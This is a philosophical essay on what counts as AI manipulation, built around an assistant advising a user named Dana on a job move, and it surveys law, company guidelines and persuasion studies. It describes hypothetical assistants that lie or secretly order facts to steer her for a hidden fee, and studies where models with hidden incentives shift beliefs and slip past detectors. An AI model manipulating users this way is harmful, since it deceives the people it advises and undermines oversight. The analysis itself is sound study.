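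Most philosophers assume that a manipulator must be able to form intentions. Jongepier and Klenk report Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but adds that he didn't mean to and hadn't realised he was doing it, which sounds odd. If an AI system has no intentions, perhaps it can only be a tool of the people who run it. This is plausible in variant 2, where the operator wants Dana to move. It is less helpful when a system finds an effective way of influencing people that nobody chose or foresaw.

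*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests starting with incentives, which a system can have without having a mind. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward during training. To find these incentives, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If training rewards the assistant in variant 2 for earning fees, the arrows run from its text to what Dana wants, then to whether she moves, and then to its reward. Its text can increase its reward by changing what she wants. In variant 3, no arrow runs from her choice to the reward. The diagrams therefore differ even though the texts are identical, and neither diagram includes what Dana valued beforehand.

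But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and a system without one may still use manipulative methods. Language models learn by imitating human writing, some of which is manipulative. The assistant in variant 3 might have learned its text from thousands of sales conversations, in which case it would be using a sales technique on Dana even though it has nothing to sell.

The paper therefore adds intent. It counts a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning for how that behaviour will affect some objective, which requires no claim about consciousness. One of the definitions it reviews, by Hal Ashton, has four conditions, and the assistant in variant 2 meets all four. It could have written something else, it can observe whether Dana books a flight, it foresees that its text makes this more likely, and it benefits if she does. The indifferent assistant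 fails the last condition.

Foresight is the hardest condition to check, because researchers can't directly observe what a language model expects to happen. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggest changing how a system's actions affect the world and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. For example, we could pay the operator for customers who stay, let the assistant adjust, and see whether it starts bringing up Dana's father first. Klenk's account suggests a similar experiment, where we could change things so that the text no longer informs people and see whether the system keeps using it. So carelessness can apply to an AI fairly well, and Cohen's features in part.

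Hiddenness can also apply, but it is difficult to measure. Asking people whether a system was trying to change their minds may itself prompt them to say yes. Few people understand how AI systems work, so almost all AI influence might count as hidden. Subjective trickery applies least well, because it requires the system to have a view about how Dana ought to think.

### An assistant that doesn't mind what Dana wants

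If the important difference between variants 2 and 3 is what the assistant is trying to achieve, developers could try to build assistants that have no goals for what people want. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers this proposal. The AI would give people relevant information, which might change their minds, but it would not select that information to move them in a particular direction.

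Byrnes uses a broad notion of optimisation, citing an essay by Alex Flint. Roughly, Flint says a system optimises for an outcome if it keeps heading there when something pushes it off course. This helps to explain how two assistants that produce the same text can differ. Suppose Dana had mentioned that her father fell last winter. The assistant in variant 2 would have sympathised, then steered the conversation back to the job. If she had said she loved the sea, it would have described the beaches. These different conversations would still tend to end with Dana wanting to move. The indifferent assistant would not steer her this way, and it gave her the same text only because of what she happened to say.

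The operator might reply that the assistant has to mention something first, so Dana can't complain that it began with the job. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Byrnes thinks this approach has a lot in its favour and fits our intuitions about manipulation well. He rejects it because he wants advanced AI to discover important truths and explain them to us, and he doubts that the kind of AI he studies can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices where we are confused and plans how to correct us. This is optimisation aimed at our beliefs, which are entangled with our desires.

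The objection succeeds against an AI that is indifferent to everything in Dana's head, but it is less clear that it succeeds against one that is indifferent only to what she chooses. Suppose an assistant aims to help her understand how moving would affect her pension. It tries to get her to believe that the move would reduce her pension if that is true, or increase it if that is true instead. The assistant that earns a fee aims to get her to move whether her pension would go up or down. An observer could tell the two apart by changing the facts and watching what each one tries to get her to believe.

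But Dana may misunderstand many things, and no assistant can correct them all at once. To begin with those that matter most to her, it needs to know how much each one matters. Her father's health matters more to her than the colour of the new office on every admissible weighting, but her values don't settle whether his health should come before the salary. The assistant could ask her where she wants to start, or choose at random. Either could still affect her decision, but the assistant would not be using the order to steer her towards the choice it favours.

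Indifference may also be hard to achieve when developers train a system on people's ratings. If customers give higher ratings once they feel sure of a decision, the assistant has an incentive to make Dana sure, whichever way she decides.

### Limits on how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, accepts that AI systems will shape what people want and proposes five constraints on how they do so. It calls these constraints meta-preferences, although the system's designers would have to specify them. A system should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. When she looks back, she should still endorse what happened. The system's influence should stay within a limit. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

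The constraint on factual beliefs rules out the lie in variant 1. The first two constraints are less helpful, because Dana will have less inner conflict and will probably endorse the result whichever way an assistant persuades her. Keeping her options open is more promising. An assistant could suggest that she ask the company for a six-month trial before she gives up her flat. Kanwal and Tran describe keeping options open as a response to uncertainty about preferences, but an assistant that was certain her values were indeterminate would have just as much reason to do it.

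The limit on influence is the constraint that Kanwal and Tran intend as a bound against manipulation. Let π be the system's policy, π₀ a baseline policy, and θₜ the person's preferences at time *t*. The system's influence at that time is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen under a policy, and *d* measures distance. Δ must stay below a maximum at every step, and its sum over all the steps must not exceed a budget, *B*.

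Let θₜ be the weight Dana gives to her career. Suppose the assistant would raise it by 0.01 a week for five weeks, from 0.5 to 0.55, which is enough to make her move. The weekly maximum is 0.06 and the budget is 0.2.

| What would happen under the baseline policy | Largest weekly Δ | Sum over five weeks | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her weight stays at 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | yes |
| A recruiter raises it to 0.55 at the same rate | 0 | 0 | yes |
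| Her parents lower it to 0.45 at the same rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | no |

So the same conversation can pass or fail depending on the baseline policy. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They say that minimal intervention may be appropriate in some contexts, but that in education we might compare the system with a human tutor.

If the baseline is minimal intervention, the bound limits influence of every kind. This avoids circularity but, like Harms's penalty, treats teaching and manipulation alike. Using a tutor as the baseline would let an AI teach. But a tutor can also flatter pupils or frighten them into agreement, and presumably we should not let an AI do the same. We would need a tutor who influences people acceptably. If that means one who doesn't manipulate them, the bound is circular, because it relies on the distinction it was supposed to draw.

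The formula has two further problems. First, it counts a lasting change again at every step. If Dana's weight stayed at 0.55 while the baseline stayed at 0.5, the measured influence would exceed the budget within two more weeks, even if the assistant never spoke to her again. Second, it compares only averages. If an assistant tossed a coin to decide whether to push her weight to 0.1 or 0.9, the average would stay at 0.5 and the measured influence would be zero.

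Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. They say we need further normative commitments about which changes count as improvements. For Dana, who isn't harming herself, it may be more useful to ask what she can reasonably demand from an adviser.

### Threats, offers and what people are owed

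Philosophers of coercion faced a similar problem in distinguishing threats from offers. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat, while a dealer who proposes to sell a car makes an offer. The obvious difference is that a threat makes someone worse off if she refuses and an offer makes her better off if she accepts, but both comparisons need a baseline.

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. He noticed that "expected" can mean either what we predict or what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what should happen, since nobody should beat him at all. Nozick suggested that when the two courses differ, we should use the one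 the recipient prefers, which makes this proposal a threat.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer relied more directly on a moral baseline. He held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than she has a right to be. A prosecutor who proposes a lighter charge in return for a guilty plea makes an offer if he is entitled to bring the serious charge, and a threat if he has no grounds for it. The defendant may find both proposals equally hard to refuse.

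We can apply the same idea to manipulation. An influence would be manipulative if the influencer, in working on someone's mind, treated her worse than she was entitled to be treated. The baseline would then be a standard of conduct rather than a state of mind, so it would not matter whether Dana's weight was 0.45 or 0.55, or had no definite value.

She is entitled not to be lied to, so variant 1 counts as manipulation. She is plausibly also entitled to advice that her adviser has not secretly arranged for profit, so variant 2 counts too. Variant 3 depends on what else she is entitled to. If she is entitled only to an adviser without hidden interests, the indifferent assistant has done nothing wrong. If she is entitled to hear the main considerations on both sides before she gets carried away, it has failed her. But it seems more natural to call that bad advice than manipulation, as we would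 if a doctor forgot to mention a side effect. Anyone who defends an entitlement account therefore has to specify which of the things an adviser owes us are relevant to manipulation.

Nozick's suggestion is less useful here than Wertheimer's. Suppose assistants usually earn hidden fees but should not. Nozick would choose between the baseline of what usually happens and the baseline of what should happen by asking which the recipient prefers. Dana may have a preference, but her neighbour has none, so this test cannot select a baseline in the neighbour's case.

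Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, proposes a moral baseline for the victim's side of manipulation. A person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice, such as a violated right, explains it in the right way. The influencer need not have intentions, so the account applies easily to AI. It also explains why Othello would have a complaint even if his wife really had been unfaithful, since Iago's scheming would still have led him to believe it. If the false belief he holds in the play had come from a bad dream instead, the result would be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated.

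An injustice can lead to a desire without making that desire manipulated. In David Enoch's example, a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains a piano, and she comes to love playing. Klenk says that her love of the piano isn't manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice. To apply this to Dana, we would have to ask whether she would have come to want the move if the assistant had treated her fairly. This is a version of the comparison with what she would have wanted otherwise, which the account requires us to make when judging whether her new preference is manipulated, but not when judging whether the assistant treated her unjustly.

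Klenk counts manipulative influence itself, as his carelessness account defines it, among the injustices he relies on. When critics mention flirting or harmless nudges, he replies that if we are prepared to call someone's behaviour manipulated, we will find some injustice behind it, however small. This reply makes the account hard to refute, but it also suggests that we may be identifying the injustice by first noticing the manipulation.

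### Do we need the word?

Allen Wood opposes moralised definitions, which make manipulation wrong by definition, just as murder is wrongful by definition. He used the example of social media to argue that "manipulative" must mean more than "bad". In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says moral argument should identify "objective facts about a situation" that give us good reasons to condemn or approve, and that words like "manipulation" are more useful if they refer to such facts.

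An entitlement account can partly meet this objection by stating each entitlement without using the word "manipulation". We can check the rule "Advisers must disclose their fees" against the facts of variant 2. Whether Dana is entitled to this disclosure is still a moral question, but we can argue that she is without first deciding that the assistant manipulated her. For example, people already expect lawyers and trustees not to profit secretly from those who rely on them, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

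Once we have such a list, though, it is less clear what the word "manipulation" adds. Sophie Gibert argues in a 2023 paper that manipulation is wrong when it violates some other right, never simply because it is manipulation, and that we can answer the important moral questions without defining it. If she is right, the collapse argument matters much less. Even if nobody can manipulate a person about matters on which her values are indeterminate, people can still lie to her, exploit her trust and conceal their interests.

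Gibert has to find an independent right for every wrongful case. This is easy in variant 1, fairly easy in variant 2, and harder if the operator in variant 2 discloses the fee. If we still object to how the assistant arranges the facts after that disclosure, we need to name a right that the arrangement violates. "A right not to have one's mind steered like that" would only restate the objection. We could say that Dana has a right to a fair summary from anyone who agrees to advise her, and that disclosing the fee doesn't cancel that right. An assistant that introduced itself as the company's recruiter would not owe her such a summary. Patricia Greenspan similarly holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between two people, which vary by relationship.

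Something has to set those terms. If the operator sets them, it could remove Dana's right to impartial advice with a sentence deep in the conditions of use. If common practice sets them, operators can weaken the right by all behaving badly, which is the same problem as with the slave who expects his daily beating. If morality sets them, people will disagree about what it requires, for example about how soon an adviser should mention an ageing father, and there may be no fact about that either.

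If nothing yet settles when an adviser must mention Dana's father, the people affected can agree on a rule, which advisers can then follow or break. The gap in Dana's values is different, because the operator can't decide for her how much her career matters by choosing a number if nothing about her settles it.

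## What do laws, developers and experiments compare against?

Legislators and AI developers have written rules that an assistant like Dana's might break, and researchers have measured how much AI systems change people's minds. Each rule or measurement needs a baseline to compare an influence with. Only some of these baselines still apply when a person's values leave her choice open.

### The European ban

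The European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits a few uses of AI outright. One of these prohibitions, in Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation and has applied since February 2025. It has four parts:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- It aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or in fact does so, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
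- As a result, she takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The articles of the Act do not define these techniques. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) suggested definitions in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, while the EU was still negotiating the text. They favoured a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers any attempt to influence someone when she is unlikely to notice the attempt, how it works, or its effects on her decisions, values and beliefs. Variant 2 fits this definition because Dana probably won't notice how the late mention of her father's age affects her. Variant 3 doesn't, because the indifferent assistant isn't trying to influence her choice.

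But Franklin and colleagues would ask whether the technique significantly reduces Dana's capacity to guide her actions by her values. Her values permit both moving and staying, so she acts consistently with them either way. The test for whether the technique is distorting seems to require a ranking, even though the definition of the technique doesn't.

In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on the prohibition, which do not bind courts. According to the guidelines, a system's techniques can be manipulative even if nobody intended them to be, for example because the system learned them in training. The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects a person's autonomy. This is a standard for conduct, and an authority could apply much of it to variant 2 by asking whether the assistant revealed what it was trying to achieve.

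The second part of the ban depends on what an informed decision is. Franklin and colleagues say that a person makes one if she understands the matter, has accurate information, is not being manipulated, and understands how the AI influences her. The condition about manipulation is circular when the question is whether she was manipulated, but the others are more useful. Dana lacks accurate information in variant 1, and in variant 2 she doesn't understand the assistant's influence. Neither problem depends on how she ranks her options. It is harder to say whether variant 2 "appreciably" impairs her ability to make an informed decision, since she has heard every relevant fact, including her father's age, by the time she decides.

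The third part is a narrower version of the no-influence baseline. It removes the technique from the conversation but keeps the assistant. Even without the technique, though, the assistant has to present the facts in some order. Suppose Dana would have stayed if the assistant had started with her father and moved if it had started with the salary. Then we can't say what she would otherwise have decided until someone chooses which order counts as being without the technique.

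This problem is smaller when an authority looks at many people. Suppose 10,000 customers face choices like Dana's. A random half see the facts in the order that earns the most fees, and the rest see them in a random order. If 60 percent of the first half move and 45 percent of the second half do, the profitable order changed the decisions of at least about 15 percent of the customers who saw it, although nobody could tell whether Dana was one of them.

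Variant 2 would probably escape the ban on the fourth part, significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. If the lie in variant 1 leads Dana to give up her flat for a salary that doesn't cover her rent, the harm is financial and easy to recognise. In variant 2, she gets the better job she was promised and sees less of her parents. On some admissible completions of her values, she is worse off than if she had stayed, and on others she is better off. But the ban also covers harm to other people. If her father relied on her to drive him to hospital and nobody else can, he may suffer a definite harm even though there is no fact about whether she was harmed.

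### The average consumer

The wording about informed decisions closely follows an older law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), which protects consumers in their dealings with traders. Suppose the assistant's operator sells Dana a relocation package, so that the directive applies. A court would usually ask how the sales pitch was likely to affect the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", rather than how it affected Dana. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the court considers an average member of that group.

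According to the directive's preamble, judges must use their own judgement, not a statistical test, to decide how a typical consumer would react. In a 2024 case about the bank Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice added that the average consumer may still have cognitive biases. The bank had offered customers loans and insurance together, and the Italian court that referred the case asked whether presenting them this way could be unfair. The Court of Justice did not treat such framing as unfair in itself.

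The average consumer is a convenient baseline because a judge doesn't have to find out what any actual customer valued. It works well for a false price, since almost any buyer would want to know the true one. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a court can also treat a trader's failure to reveal a commercial purpose as a misleading omission, unless the purpose is already clear from context. This would apply to a hidden fee whatever the customer wanted.

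But the omission must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision he would not otherwise have made. For choices like Dana's, a judge would have to decide how much this imaginary person cares about his career. With the scores used earlier, moving is the better option when career has a weight above about 0.545. If the assistant's text raises that weight by 0.05, it changes the decision of someone who starts at 0.5, but not of someone who starts at 0.3 or 0.7. If no fact about consumers in general determines the average consumer's weight, the judge has to choose one, and that choice decides the case.

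The average-consumer standard also suits a poster better than a conversation. Everyone who passes a poster sees the same words, so it makes sense to ask how a typical passer-by would take them. Dana's assistant responds to what she tells it, including what she has said about her father, so its replies aren't written for an average consumer. A court could treat people who have said what Dana said as a group, but if it defined the group in enough detail, she would be the only member.

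### A ban on distorting preferences

Franklin and colleagues objected that the draft Act covered only the distortion of behaviour. They pointed out that preferences and behaviour influence each other. A system that learns what someone likes changes what it shows her, which changes what she does and then what she likes. They also worried that a system might distort a preference now and affect behaviour only much later, when it would be hard to connect the two. They proposed that the Act expressly prohibit systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences. The final Act refers only to behaviour.

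The worry about delay is reasonable. An assistant could spend a year getting Dana to care more about her career without ever mentioning a job abroad. When a recruiter then phoned to offer her one, she would accept after a conversation in which nobody did anything wrong. The final wording has no time limit, so the ban might still apply, but an authority would struggle to prove that the assistant caused her decision.

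It is less clear what would count as distorting Dana's preference. If we copied the third part of the ban, a distorted preference would be one that she would not otherwise have had. Her friend who describes his years abroad could also give her such a preference, so only the technique would distinguish the assistant from him. If distortion instead means moving her away from what she really prefers, it has a clear meaning for her brother, who has a ranking, but for Dana only if the assistant takes her outside every admissible completion. The assistant can earn its fee without doing so.

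Franklin and colleagues propose a definition of preference that includes any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something. This covers the pleasure Dana takes in picturing a flat by the sea, even though that pleasure may fade within hours. A ban on materially distorting preferences in this sense would be harder to apply, because it would need a baseline for passing moods as well as for settled values.

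The Act has a separate rule against exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Parliament's draft included vulnerabilities connected with personality traits, and Franklin and colleagues wanted to widen this to all relatively stable psychological traits, such as suggestibility. The final text lists only age, disability and a person's social or economic situation. Neither this list nor the earlier proposals would cover people merely because they have no ranking of a career against living near their parents. Lacking a ranking makes them easier to steer, but it isn't a stable trait, since most people lack one for some choices and not for others.

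### Developers' rules

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave. Under its honesty rules, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant. The document adds that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

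The disclosure check works surprisingly well for Dana. To disclose what it was doing, the assistant in variant 2 would have to tell her, "I am leaving your father until later because customers who think about their parents early tend not to move." Most advisers would be uncomfortable saying this, and we can see that without knowing how she ranks her options. The check is weaker against an adviser who is comfortable with everything he does, as Egon the narcissist might be.

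The constitution also lets operators restrict or adjust Claude's behaviour, but forbids them to use it to manipulate users against their interests. This wording has the same gap as the test for harm in European law. If it is indeterminate whether moving is in Dana's interests, an operator could argue that steering her towards it isn't against her interests. The better reading is probably that hiding the fee is against her interests whether or not the move is.

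The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, instruct its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and count selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. This test concerns the system's aim, so it separates variant 2 from variant 3 more directly than a test based on Dana's values could. But the agenda in variant 2 belongs to the operator, so a rule about the model's own agenda isn't enough by itself. "Selective" also implies a fair selection to compare with, which any answer short enough to read can only approximate.

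Both companies chose these standards themselves and can revise them. They also have commercial interests in how much their systems may influence customers, so it matters whether outsiders can measure that influence.

### What a control group shows

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems and skilled human persuaders could change people's minds. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved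 them.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters did slightly better after practising against the AI that had beaten them, but still fell 4.1 points short of it. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly as the debaters and keep its messages as short as theirs. This cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

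The experiment needs a control group because people's answers can change for reasons other than persuasion. They may think about the question for longer, get bored, or mark the scale differently the second time. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, these effects should be about the same in both, and the difference between the groups is what the persuasive conversation caused. Researchers can therefore use a control group to estimate the no-influence baseline for a whole population.

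A shift in opinion can't by itself show that anyone was manipulated, because informing people and misleading them can produce the same shift. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in the conversations and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. So a 13-point shift might come from accurate information or from falsehoods, and we can't determine which from its size or from participants' impressions.

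In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average donation was 21.3 pence higher among those who talked to the AI and 6.6 pence higher among those who talked to professional canvassers. The AI's effect on behaviour was large, but this is hardly evidence of harm. Someone who thinks the AI manipulated these donors has to point to something it did, or to something the donors valued more than the donation.

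A control group also cannot show whether participants had a settled view to begin with. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points against 5.4. They may have had less settled attitudes, or they may just have had more to learn. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants may have gone back to real views they held before, but we would expect much the same result if they had simply made up an answer again in a new context without the AI.

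### Hidden incentives

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Dana's situation. The researchers asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to choose an everyday question and discuss it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The assistant had a hidden incentive that the researchers classed as harmful, one they classed as prosocial, or none. In each case, it tailored its advice to some participants and not to others, which made six conditions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a statement related to the incentive.

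Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, but the median change, with falls counted as negative, was close to zero. The odds of shifting towards the belief that the harmful incentive favoured were about twice as high in the conditions with that incentive. Shen and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes lasted.

One of their questions is nearly the same as Dana's. The participant is debating whether to spend more time on a career to earn more money, or to improve her quality of life. She rates the statement "Overworking can improve life outcomes", and the harmful incentive is to put productivity ahead of well-being. The researchers therefore chose which direction was the bad one. For someone who has no settled ranking of money and free time, a shift towards work is not obviously for the worse. This is easy to miss because "overworking" means working too much, and a person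 who thought the extra hours were worth it would describe them differently.

The researchers' framework is more careful than their choice of statement, because it separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is harmful. They identify manipulation by how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits weaknesses, and whether it is tailored to the person. An assistant with a hidden prosocial incentive can therefore manipulate someone even if there is no fact about what she values, though calling the incentive "prosocial" may require such a fact.

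They also ran all the conversations through existing manipulation detectors, which prompt a language model to look for deception, manipulative tactics or unfairness. Eight of the nine scores had almost no relation to how far participants' beliefs moved. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the assistant was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Shen and colleagues conclude that finding manipulation in a text and predicting belief change are different tasks, and that safety work should shift towards measuring the effect on people's beliefs. The first point is right, and we should expect it if manipulation is a matter of conduct, because a manipulator may fail to change anyone's mind and honest teaching may change people's beliefs. But for the same reason, measuring belief change can't replace looking for manipulation. The detectors may also just be poor. Two trained people who rated a sample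 of the conversations for manipulation agreed only moderately.

### Deliberation as a standard

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, looked for a standard for telling good influence from bad without deciding which opinions are correct. They chose deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The difference between the two polls shows roughly how public opinion would change given the time and resources to consider the matter.

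The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, climate policy, elections, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers had 4,088 Americans either discuss the same proposals with one of six AI models or chat with it about travel. They didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after talking to an AI with the average change in the poll.

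The two were positively related for both the political proposals and the ones about chatbots, but not in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable. But the AI conversations, unlike the polls, did not bring people's opinions closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the polls, and grew by a negligible 0.03 after the AI conversations. The spread of opinions also shrank in the polls. It grew slightly with the AI, but this change was not clearly different from the control group's. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the models told people what they wanted to hear.

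This standard is a modest version of idealised reflection, with the great advantage that somebody has actually carried it out. It has some of the same problems as the imaginary kind. Experts have to select the briefing materials, and the researchers concede that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". If different materials or a different order of sessions would have led the sample to different views, the standard depends partly on the organisers' choices.

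A match between the averages is also weak evidence of how an AI changed people's minds. An assistant that frightened everyone into supporting whatever a deliberative poll had favoured would score very well. The researchers acknowledge that a model might also score badly because it gave people better information than the poll did and led them the other way, so they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They suggest investigating large differences one at a time, especially any that would benefit the model's developer.

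Averages can also hide large changes. If an AI moved half its users' ratings up and the other half's down by the same amount, the poll average would be the same as if nobody had changed their mind. Averages are even less suited to Dana's question, because people don't need a common policy on how far to live from their parents. By contrast, voters deliberating about a carbon tax are trying to settle on one policy for everyone, so it makes sense to ask where the group ended up.

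### Values that no transcript records

Most philosophers would evaluate an influence by the person's own values. This is hardest in real conversations, where researchers can't ask anyone questions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to do it for 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over one week in December 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentic to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values.

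They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might pressure her into thinking that economic needs should override protecting the environment, or the opposite. Either would be a distorted value judgement if it wasn't authentically hers, so the researchers leave each user to decide which judgement is right. They say that values are something "each person must discover for themselves."

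A transcript seldom shows what a user's values are, so the researchers mainly measured what they call disempowerment potential instead. For value judgements, this means how far the user hands moral questions over to the AI, from occasionally asking its opinion (mild) to saying she trusts only its ethical guidance (severe). Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and its ratings on a test set were usually within one level of human ratings. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were rated severe for value judgements. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

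They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who came back to say she regretted following the AI's advice. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of the conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and said afterwards, "it wasn't me". The researchers found no distorted value judgements in this sample, but they warn that there may still have been some, because people may not notice such a change or may not tell the AI about it.

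Dana's case gives a further reason why nobody would find one. If nothing about her settles how much her career matters, then no judgement about it is more authentic to her values than any other, so there is nothing to find. Regret is no substitute, since she might regret either leaving her parents or turning down the job. The measure of potential avoids this problem because it depends on who does the judging. If Dana asked the assistant to decide for her and it told her to go, the raters could record that she had handed over the decision even if they didn't know what she should have decided.

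But in variant 2, she never hands it over. She asks for facts, gets them, and makes up her own mind. A rater who noticed how late her father came up might still mark the conversation down for biased information, but he could not see the fee.

The study also supports the suspicion that approval is a poor test. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was lower where the researchers had found distorted actions or value judgements, which is unsurprising because they had often identified these by the user's regret.

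| Study | Compares people with | Measures | Who chose the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | a control group that discussed something neutral | change | nobody, since it has no standard for good influence |
| Shen and colleagues | their own earlier ratings | change, in directions classed as harmful or prosocial | the researchers |
| Hewitt and colleagues | people who took part in deliberative polls | departure from a standard | the researchers, who adopted an existing procedure |
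| Sharma and colleagues | their own values, where these show | mostly the risk of departure from those values | the researchers chose the test, and left the values to each user |

### Looking across conversations

Dana reads the same text in variants 2 and 3, so any method that judges a conversation by its transcript, including the manipulation detectors and the disempowerment ratings, has to give both the same score. Shen and colleagues could tell their conditions apart because they had written the incentives themselves, but a regulator investigating a real company would not know its incentives at the start.

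The difference could still show up across many conversations. Suppose a regulator compares thousands of transcripts from assistants that earn a fee when customers move with thousands from assistants that don't. If the assistants that earn a fee regularly wait until the customer has started looking at flats to mention ageing parents, and the others mention them at varying points, the fee is probably affecting the order in which topics come up. The regulator could then ask the operator to explain the pattern without deciding how much any customer ought to care about their parents.
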